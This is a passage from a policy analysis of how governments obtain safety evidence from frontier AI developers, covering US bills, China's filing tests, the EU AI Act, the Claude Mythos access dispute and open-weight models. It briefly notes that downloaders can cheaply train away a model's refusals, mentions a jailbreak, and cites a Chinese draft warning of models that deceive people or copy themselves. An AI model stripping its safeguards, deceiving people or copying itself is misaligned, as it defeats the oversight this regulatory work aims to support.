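| Status in early December | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to disclose a good deal of evidence without requiring them to get approval. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They would have to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they released a model. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers could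 redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but would have to justify each redaction and send officials the full text.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not soften an alarming passage before officials read it. This is a clear improvement on METR's voluntary assessment of Anthropic, from which the company removed much of the evidence.

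One clause would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement would contain only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The fine for not having one would be $10,000 a day, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The July text is also inconsistent about the yearly compliance audit. One clause gives officials only a redacted report, while another requires developers to send them unredacted copies of anything they publish with redactions.

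The bill has separate rules for emergencies. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to give reasons and justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in court. The penalty for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

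No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to repeat the June directive, although a future administration might cite a different security concern. A jailbreak as narrow as the one Anthropic described would probably not justify an emergency order.

The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in California's law. Trahan's revision does not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, and still contains no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, had not formally joined the new one.

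The MONITOR Act would turn the informal veto into an approval system. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, instead of releasing it and waiting to see whether officials objected. The regulator would have to decide which test results are good enough, a problem that earlier proposals for AI approval left unsolved.

The SAFE AI Act would probably give officials the best view of a developer's work, because government evaluators would work inside the company. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) introduced the proposal on 19 November, and a full discussion draft followed. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research. But most of these measures would begin only after 18 months, and CAISI would need a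 much larger budget to staff them.

PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would collect evidence differently. Developers would have to file a model's weights with the NSA at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The NSA could then test the model thoroughly, but anyone who broke into the agency might be able to steal the weights of several companies' models, which are their most valuable property.

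In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) identified the negotiators as John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and reported that companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof of reasonable precautions.

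Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement in June that the government should have the power to block unsafe models.

None of these proposals was law in early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

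### China's filing system

In China, a company needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it can offer a typical chatbot to the public. The main legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Measures do not cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

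The procedure works much like approval, although it is officially a filing. Companies apply through the regulator's provincial office, which reviews the application before passing it to the national office. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after the regulator had cleared it.

The application contains the company's assessment of its own service, its user agreement, its instructions to data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Officials also get access to the service so they can ask it their own questions.

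In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets out what the company must test. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. Staff must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

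These pass marks give Chinese officials agreed endpoints, which Western proposals for AI approval lack. They were easier to write because most concern content, which officials can score one answer at a time. The 31 risks include threats to state power and "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

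Heron's developer could probably pass without disclosing the April trial. The test questions might include requests for dangerous instructions, and Heron would have to refuse almost all of them. But the standard does not require a company to measure whether a model makes novices better at planning a biological experiment, or what it can do with its safeguards off. A draft of the 2024 document told companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it included no test for these risks.

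Chinese officials take such dangers seriously elsewhere. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the regulator's guidance, discusses loss of control over AI and its misuse to develop weapons. But the framework isn't binding, so a company can launch a chatbot without satisfying it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but leaves the details to other rules.

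The regulator could ask for more under the existing Measures. Article 19 requires companies to cooperate with inspections, explain the sources and scale of their training data and how their algorithms work, and provide technical support. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. This power could extend to evidence such as the April trial, but there is little public sign that officials use it that way.

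The regulator had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, 346 by the end of March 2025 and more than 600 by November 2025, according to its own announcements. Companies that build a product on a model already on the list can usually use a simpler local registration. The totals show that officials can handle many applications when the tests are standard, but not how carefully they read each one. The published lists name the services and companies but don't include the evidence, so an assessor in another country learns only that a service passed.

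| | US federal practice | China's filing system |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Strong cyber capabilities for the voluntary review; a national security concern for export controls | Offering a generative AI service that could influence opinion to the public in mainland China |
| Evidence | Early access to the model, and whatever else the developer agrees to provide | A self-assessment, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and access for officials' own tests |
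| Recipient | The NSA and other federal agencies, under unpublished terms | The Cyberspace Administration's provincial and national offices |
| Sanction | No formal penalty for declining the review, but export controls can cut off access | No lawful launch without clearance; orders to correct or suspend a service; blocking of foreign services that break the rules |

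## Will developers disclose, delay or stay away?

When a country makes evidence a condition of entry, a foreign developer can hand over the evidence, hand it over late or sell elsewhere. If it sells elsewhere, the country's residents may be safer, but officials learn nothing about the model. A condition that mostly drives developers away therefore fails to obtain evidence, even if it keeps some dangerous products out.

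### The developer's calculation

Leaving aside delay and competition, a developer that cares only about money will disclose if

*P* > *C* + *L* + *S*

*P* is the profit the developer expects from the market while the model is current, excluding the cost of training, which it has already paid. *C* is the cost of compliance, *L* is the expected loss from leaks of the evidence, and *S* is the expected loss from other countries making the same demand after seeing it succeed.

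Suppose the imaginary model Heron would earn $120 million in one country during the 12 months before a better model replaces it. The dossier would cost $50 million. The developer estimates a 1% chance of a leak that would cost it $2 billion, so *L* is $20 million. It expects similar demands elsewhere to cost $30 million. The right-hand side comes to $100 million, so the developer discloses and is $20 million better off.

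If the regulator takes three months to examine the dossier and forbids sales in the meantime, the developer loses a quarter of its selling time, *P* falls to $90 million and the developer stays away. The developer would have disclosed the same evidence under a filing rule that let Heron go on sale at once.

Competition can reverse the decision again. If Heron is missing from the market, customers may sign up with a rival and stay there. If the developer expects this to lose it $25 million in later years, entering the market is worth $115 million even with the three-month wait, so it discloses after all. Staying out might also lose it sales in other countries, because a bank with offices in Paris and New York would probably rather buy a model that all its staff can use.

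These sums are for a developer whose evidence is unremarkable. If the April trial showed that Heron helps novices plan a biological attack, the developer would also expect an assessor to demand stronger safeguards, and it might fear lawsuits. The developers with the worst results therefore have the most reason to stay away. Officials could treat a developer's absence as weak evidence of bad results, but they can't easily distinguish a company that is hiding such results from one that thinks the market is too small.

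### Five small markets

Suppose five countries are each worth $40 million a year to Heron's developer, but each requires a separate dossier, with its own format and tests, that costs $50 million. The developer would lose $10 million in each country, so it would abandon all five. If the countries instead accepted one shared dossier costing $60 million, the developer would earn $200 million and keep $140 million after paying for the dossier.

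No government in the first case made an unreasonable demand. A country worth $120 million to the developer could have made the same demand and received its dossier. The five countries lose access because they ask separately for work that the developer needs to do only once.

A dossier that five countries accept may be stored in five places, which increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it during the year.

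| | One assessor holds the dossier for all five countries | Each country holds its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak | 1% | 4.9% |
| Developer's gain if a leak would cost $1 billion | $130 million | $91 million |
| Developer's gain if a leak would cost $5 billion | $90 million | A loss of $105 million |

With five copies, the developer leaves all five countries if it thinks a leak would cost more than about $2.9 billion, compared with $14 billion with one copy. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the five recipients are equally careful, which makes the five-copy arrangement look safer than it is, because a spy would target the least careful one.

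The damage from a leak also depends on what is in the dossier. A model's weights may be worth billions to a thief, while a summary of the April trial is worth very little to a rival. Five governments could probably all hold the summary without frightening the developer, as long as no more than one held the weights.

A small country can also benefit from asking after a large market has. Once the developer has prepared a dossier for the large market, supplying another copy costs little more than translating it and sending it securely. A government is far more likely to get documents that already exist than responses to a form it designs itself.

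### Drugs that arrive late or never

Drug companies have faced this choice for decades. In *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (2005), the economists Patricia Danzon, Richard Wang and Liang Wang followed 85 new drugs in 25 countries during the 1990s. Companies made only 55% of the possible launches. They launched 73 of the drugs in the United States, 66 in Germany, 26 in Portugal and 13 in Japan. Countries with small markets or low expected prices had fewer launches and longer waits.

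Japan's figure is surprising because the country was then the world's second-largest drug market. One reason for the figure was that Japan's regulator generally wanted trials in Japanese patients, so a company with a complete American dossier still had to repeat expensive work. In 1998 Japan began to accept foreign trials if a smaller study showed that the results applied to Japanese patients.

The problem shrank but didn't disappear. In March 2023 Japan's health ministry counted 143 drugs that American or European regulators had approved and Japan had not. For 86, no company had started the work needed for a Japanese application. More than half of the 86 came from start-ups, many of which have no office in Japan. That December, the ministry announced that companies would usually no longer need a separate early trial in Japanese volunteers before including Japanese patients in an international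 study. Frequent cuts to Japanese drug prices also deter companies, so the demand for local evidence explains only some of the missing drugs.

Europe offers a cleaner comparison, because a company needs only one dossier and one decision to be allowed to sell a new drug in every EU country. New drugs still reach some countries much later than others, which suggests that paperwork isn't the main obstacle. A survey published in 2023 by the industry federation EFPIA found that patients waited about four months after approval in Germany and about two and a half years in Romania. In the average country, fewer than half of the recently approved drugs were available. EFPIA lobbies for better prices, and some of the delay comes from slow national decisions about what public insurance will pay for. Even so, a shared dossier isn't enough to bring a company into a market that pays badly.

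Danzon and colleagues found another reason for companies to stay away, similar to *S* in the developer's calculation. Some governments set drug prices based on what other countries pay, and traders can buy a drug in one country and resell it at a higher price in another. A company that accepts a low price in Portugal may therefore lose money in Germany. An AI developer has less to fear from low prices, but it may refuse a small country's demand for evidence because it expects larger countries to make the same demand.

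### Whether Europe's demands spread

A large market can sometimes influence what companies do everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, because global companies often follow EU rules worldwide rather than make a separate European product. Bradford gives five conditions for it:

- The market is too valuable to leave.
- Its regulators can enforce their rules.
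- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Treating that market differently from others is costly.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. They thought parts of the Act would probably affect products outside Europe, especially those of large American technology companies. A rule about training data, for example, affects an early stage of development, so a company that wanted to comply only in Europe would need to build two models. By contrast, a company could easily show only European users a notice that they are talking to a machine.

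Anthropic's revenue gives a rough test of the first condition. About a third of it came from outside the United States in 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on the company's stock-market filing by the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网. The investment research firm Sacra's *Anthropic* puts total revenue that year at $4.6 billion, so foreign customers brought in about $1.5 billion, and EU customers only part of that. But Anthropic's revenue rose to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

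If EU customers provided a tenth of the 2026 figure, which is only a guess, they would have paid $3.3 billion in nine months. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in that time, including training, and a tenth of that is $1.9 billion. The EU would therefore have contributed at least $1.4 billion before sales costs and other overheads. Even a $100 million dossier would not be a good reason to leave.

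The risk of a leak might deter the largest developers, for whom a regulator's security probably matters much more than the amount of paperwork it requires. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. If a leak would destroy a tenth of that value, a 1% chance of one would mean an expected loss of almost $1 billion, roughly ten times the cost of the expensive dossier.

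Regional revenue can also overstate what a company would lose if the EU excluded one of its AI models. In 2024 Meta earned about 23% of its revenue in Europe, and Alphabet about 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Most of that revenue came from advertising, which would continue without the model. However, the AI Act bases its maximum fine on a company's worldwide turnover. A company that makes billions from advertising and very little from its European AI users might decide it is safer not to offer them the model.

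The other conditions hold less well. The AI Office has broad powers but few specialists. European users cannot easily move, although they can often find another model. Developers can also easily treat Europe differently, since they can block a country's users within a day.

Disclosure is even easier to confine to one place. If Heron's developer runs the April trial because the EU requires it, the results apply to Heron everywhere, and any safeguard the developer adds may protect users in Brazil as well as Belgium. But the developer can choose to send the report to the EU alone. The Brussels effect is therefore more likely to spread testing than evidence. Officials in Brazil would see the results only if the EU published or shared them, or if Brazil passed a similar law, which Bradford treats as a separate, legal form of the effect.

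### ChatGPT, Bard and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority tested a developer's willingness to comply before the AI Act existed. On 31 March 2023 it announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI immediately blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then listed the changes that would allow the service to return, and OpenAI restored it on 28 April.

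Four weeks is fast. Losing the market must have helped, but the demands were also easy to meet. OpenAI published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It did not have to give anyone a technical dossier or change the model.

OpenAI also risked losing access to countries other than Italy. Italy was applying a privacy law that covers the whole EU, and in mid-April the national authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. If OpenAI had refused, other countries could have used the same law to stop the service. Developers are usually less willing to disclose evidence when other countries might copy the demand, but this probably made OpenAI more willing, because those countries could just as easily have copied the ban.

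The EU launch of Google's chatbot Bard is a closer parallel to making market access depend on evidence. By May 2023, Google had opened Bard to users in about 180 countries, but not in the EU. In June it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in Europe, that it would launch Bard in the EU within days. The regulator responded publicly that it had not seen a detailed briefing or an assessment of the risks to people's data. Google postponed the launch, answered the regulator's questions, gave users more information and control, and released Bard in the EU on 13 July. It also agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

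Irish officials could not require Google to get approval before launching Bard, but they could demand documents and, if necessary, order Google to stop. A delay of about a month was enough to get them, because Europeans were already using ChatGPT and every week of delay helped Google's rival. But the documents concerned privacy, and Google had far less reason to guard them than a developer would have to guard its methods or the April trial.

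In January 2025 the Italian authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and banned the app. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from a Brussels think tank, this took 72 hours, and regulators in 13 jurisdictions investigated the company.

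OpenAI and DeepSeek faced the same regulator under the same law, but OpenAI was selling subscriptions in Europe and wanted to stay there long term. DeepSeek's app was free, and anyone could still download its weights. DeepSeek may also have worried about how the Chinese government would react if it opened its records to foreign officials. The ban reduced the number of Italians sending data to DeepSeek but did not lead the company to disclose any evidence.

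### Meta's missing models

In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. When Meta released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence for its multimodal versions excluded people living in the EU and companies based there, though they could still use other firms' products that contained the models. The licence for Llama 4 had a similar exclusion in April 2025.

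Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models from the EU is weak proof that evidence requirements drive developers away, although critics of regulation often cite it. The AI Act's duties for such models did not yet apply, and Meta's dispute was about privacy. In June 2024 the Irish privacy regulator had asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still intended to release the models in the United Kingdom, whose privacy law is very similar, so it was probably reacting as much to how regulators applied the law as to what the law required.

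Withholding the models also cost Meta little, because it gave the weights away and earned its European income from advertisements. It might have gained if disappointed European companies pressed their governments for looser rules. In September 2024, several of them signed an open letter with Meta that complained about inconsistent regulation. A developer may stay out of a market for a while to get a condition of access changed, even when it could afford to meet that condition.

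Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The company stayed in the European market without promising to file model reports, though the Act still bound it. Because Meta could refuse to file and still sell its products, its decision doesn't show how developers would respond if market access depended on filing.

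### Russian reviews of source code

The Russian government often required Western companies that wanted to sell firewalls, antivirus programs and software with encryption in Russia to let accredited laboratories examine the source code, which is roughly comparable to a model's weights. Officials said they were looking for hidden flaws that foreign spies might use. Reuters reported in 2017 that Russia had carried out 13 such reviews of Western products between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the next three years, as relations with the West collapsed.

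Cisco, IBM, SAP and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were among the companies that agreed. They generally limited the risk by letting inspectors read the code only in a secure room, where it couldn't be copied. Reuters found no cyberattack traceable to a review. That is only mildly reassuring, because an inspector who spotted a flaw and used it later would have tried to leave no trace.

Symantec, an American maker of antivirus software, stopped accepting reviews in 2016, saying that the laboratory was not independent enough of the Russian state. It had accepted them before, so neither the cost of compliance nor the principle of disclosure can fully explain the change. Companies with similar products and access to the same market made opposite decisions, apparently because they disagreed about how far they could trust the assessor.

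Compliance also alarmed American politicians. In October 2017 Reuters revealed that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a laboratory with links to the Russian military review ArcSight, a program that the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its networks. Congress responded in 2018 by requiring the Pentagon's software suppliers to disclose certain foreign reviews of their code. By then Symantec and McAfee, another security company, had said they would no longer allow governments to inspect their source code.

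A frontier developer that sells to the American armed forces might have the same worry, because letting foreign officials examine its weights may endanger a contract worth more than the foreign market. The right-hand side of the calculation then needs another term for customers who leave because of who the developer gave access to.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026, the AI Act could not be enforced against it. Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software, but did not put the model on general sale. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that 12 American technology companies formed the core group and that another 40 organisations had access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model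 and published its assessment. POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's said it was discussing Mythos with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

The European Commission also failed to get access to Mythos at first, despite weeks of trying and four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). Members of the European Parliament were furious and argued that the EU needed advanced models of its own. European banks were alarmed because Mythos could quickly expose flaws in their ageing software, and large American banks already had access.

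Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because the model was not on its market. The Commission also could not use its enforcement powers on any model until August. Its request to Anthropic was therefore voluntary rather than a condition of market access, and the company had little to lose by declining.

The British institute had no market-access condition to enforce either. It had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and experience of testing at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted the best outside testers with the least bureaucracy and risk of leaks, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity". A skilled and secure assessor makes disclosure less burdensome and risky for a developer and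 can give it useful findings. These benefits seem to have mattered more in April than the EU's future right to impose fines.

Anthropic may not have been free to choose. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, and the company had already clashed with the US government over military uses of AI, so granting that access would have risked another quarrel. The public record does not show whether the preference for Britain reflected the institute's quality, American policy or both.

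In May, OpenAI offered its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with security briefings from its engineers. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, described competitors presenting themselves as alternatives while the EU waited for Anthropic. OpenAI had no more legal obligation to offer access than Anthropic did. It presumably hoped to win customers and goodwill, which suggests that competition can produce some access even where the law can't yet.

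Anthropic changed its position at the end of May, when it told the Commission that it would admit the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The market condition could have influenced the decision by then, because Anthropic was preparing a wider release and the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had warned that the EU would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began. But OpenAI's offer and the political anger in Brussels also gave Anthropic reason to admit ENISA, and a change of mind in Washington may have done so too.

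ENISA had to wait again for the next version, Mythos 5. Selected partners received it in June, and ENISA gained access three months later, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The announcement came on 10 September, less than six weeks after the Commission could begin to enforce the Act. That timing fits the idea that Anthropic preferred to cooperate before it had to, though Regnier credited "constructive engagement".

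The EU also received less than the headlines implied. ENISA helps defend European computer systems and does not enforce the AI Act against developers. Access to Mythos 5 lets it search for flaws in European software and judge how dangerous the model's hacking skills are. That access does not include Anthropic's training records, internal test results or reasons for thinking the model is safe.

### When the seller's government can stop the sale

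The EU can't obtain evidence by threatening to exclude a model if the developer's own government already bans its export. In *P* > *C* + *L* + *S*, such a ban reduces *P* to zero. This weakness became clear in June 2026, when an American directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called the episode the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch" in its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The council argued that running American models on computers in France might give the French government something to bargain with, but would not stop Washington from cutting off the service.

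Washington chose the order in which organisations regained access to Mythos 5. The first, on 26 June, were American, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). CEPS complained that the EU had been "queuing" to see a threat to its own infrastructure, and that the United States could shut the EU out overnight.

A developer's home country can also allow sales but forbid disclosure. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May. If a similar rule returned, the Commission could order Heron's developer to hand over the model's weights and American law could forbid it to comply. China already prohibits organisations from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without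 official permission. A developer facing conflicting laws may leave the market even if it is willing to disclose.

The same conflict arose over company audits, and the United States, which controlled access to the market, eventually prevailed. Under American law, inspectors must be able to check the audits of companies whose shares trade in the United States. For more than a decade China refused to let them examine the auditors of Chinese companies, citing state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove a company's shares from American exchanges after three consecutive years without inspection. China signed an agreement to allow inspections in August 2022, and by December the inspectors reported that they had full access to the firms they had selected.

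The threat worked because it hurt the Chinese state as well as the companies. About 200 Chinese companies stood to lose access to American investors. Even so, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, had announced two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, and the inspectors could not check their later audits.

The EU may have similar leverage over Washington. The Trump administration has made exports of American AI an official goal, and European customers who fear suddenly losing access to American models or never getting evidence about them have a reason to buy elsewhere. But American investors could buy other shares instead of Chinese ones, while the EU has no frontier developer that matches the leading American ones.

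### When the buyer needs the model more

A threat to remove a model works only if the developer believes the country would carry it out. Suppose European companies and households would lose $3 billion a year in benefits without Heron, while its developer would lose $300 million in profit. The developer could refuse to disclose and reasonably expect the Commission to give way first.

The Commission's threat to remove Heron becomes believable if Europeans have a good substitute. If a rival model would give them 95% of the same benefit, losing Heron would cost them $150 million, half of what its developer would lose. The threat is more believable still if the rival's developer has already handed over its evidence. A regulator therefore gains from having several capable developers in its market. But if they all refused together, carrying out the threat would again mainly harm the regulator's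 own citizens.

Europe may have needed Mythos less than the alarm suggested. LaCasse reported that Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already using weaker models to patch their software successfully. De Vries did not regard the new models as a security "doomsday". Still, the newest model's advantage is likely to matter most when attackers have it too, which is when a government would find it hardest to deny the developer market access.

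The Commission can partly avoid this trap by fining a developer instead of removing its model, because Europeans then keep the service. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine rises with a developer's turnover in the previous financial year. For Anthropic, the maximum is about $138 million in 2026 and will be well over $1 billion in 2027. A fine of that size could exceed the cost of almost any dossier, but the Commission can collect it only from a company that has assets in Europe or wants to keep selling there.

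## Do open weights and unreleased models escape the condition?

A developer that publishes open weights may have no assets or customers in a country that demands evidence. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't sell it, so there are no sales to ban.

### From upload to user

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model with the worrying April trial, has no office in Europe. On 1 June it publishes Heron's weights on Hugging Face instead of selling access. People copy the files to other sites. A cloud company offers Heron from a data centre in Frankfurt, and a software firm in Lyon uses it to build a laboratory assistant, which a public hospital buys. A student in Ghent runs Heron at home.

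This can happen quickly. DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to cloud customers by the end of the month.

Formally, a developer doesn't avoid the AI Act by publishing a model's weights. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer places a model on the EU market when it uploads the model to a public site for download. The developer, not the site that stores the files, is then the "provider", the company that owes the Act's duties. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show whom the AI Office would pursue.

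| Who handles Heron | What the EU could require | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The same evidence as from a company that sells access | It may ignore the request if it has nothing in Europe to lose |
| The hosting site | Removal of the files, probably under the EU's law on illegal online content | It has no evidence beyond what the developer uploaded, and copies exist elsewhere |
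| The cloud company | Cooperation over a model it offers commercially | It knows how customers use Heron but not how the developer trained it |
| The Lyon firm | Information about its own product, and sometimes about Heron itself | It can't describe training it never saw |
| The hospital | Nothing about the model, but it can refuse to buy without evidence | It can only influence firms that want its business |
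| The student | Nothing, because the Act does not regulate personal use | |

The developer is the only one of the six with the April results. If Heron poses systemic risk, the Act requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation available to the AI Office for ten years. A developer that never appoints one breaks the law, but the Commission may be unable to collect the fine.

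Hosting sites can cut off access to a model quickly when they choose to. Hugging Face did this in 2022 with GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an offensive message board, but people had already copied it. A recall order against Heron would also leave copies in use. It would make the model harder to find and might persuade the cloud company to drop it, but the student would still have a working copy.

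Anyone who downloads Heron can also train away its refusals, usually for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. The European Commission (2025) treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and it concedes that few modifications currently do. Removing Heron's safeguards might well change its systemic risk, but would take far less than a third of the original computing power. In practice, probably nobody would have to test or report on the altered version.

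### The open-source exemption

The AI Act excuses developers of some open models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because releasing the weights doesn't reveal what data the model was trained on.

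To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. A licence limited to research doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama doesn't qualify, even though many people call it open source.

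The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. The developer of an open-weight model must then meet the same documentation, testing and incident-reporting requirements as the developer of a closed one. This seems right, since a developer can correct a dangerous closed model after release but can't recall weights it has published.

The difficulty is that the Act presumes systemic risk only above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, and capable open models can stay below that. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

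6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

That is a third of the threshold. Hy3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Tencent, has 295 billion parameters but uses 21 billion at a time, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. By the same formula, Tencent would have had to train it on about 79 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than five times as many as DeepSeek used.

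The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel. But the extra duties then start when the Commission informs the developer, and by then people may have been downloading the model for months. If Heron fell below the threshold and qualified as open source, its developer could publish it on 1 June without having run the April trial or written anything the AI Office could request.

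### When the licence excludes Europe

Some developers publish a model for the world but forbid Europeans to use it. Tencent (2025) did this with its image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0. The licence, dated 28 September 2025, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The AI Act can't be the whole explanation, because the UK had no comparable law. Tencent may have been as worried about copyright or privacy.

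Such a clause can move the AI Act's duties from the developer to another firm. Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies a model outside the EU normally remains its provider even if another firm builds it into a product for the EU. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the firm that brings the model in becomes the provider. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines the same way. Another law firm, Weil, advises American developers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude European use in their contracts (*Are you a GPAI model provider*).

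The rule always makes someone responsible, but often it is someone who can't supply the evidence. If Heron's licence excluded the EU, the Lyon firm would have to document where the training data came from. If Heron also posed systemic risk, the firm would have to provide state-of-the-art safety tests. It could perhaps pay for some tests, but it couldn't reconstruct the training records. Its only safe choice would be to use another model, so the rule would keep Heron out of the firm's product without producing any evidence.

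The rule also works less well for cloud companies and private users. It applies to a firm that builds the model into a system, so a cloud company that offers only the model may argue that it has not built a system. The Ghent student can download Heron in breach of the licence without involving any European firm. A developer may not have clearly excluded the EU if its only precaution is a sentence in the licence and the download link still works in Paris. The AI Office could argue that such a developer has placed the model on the EU market.

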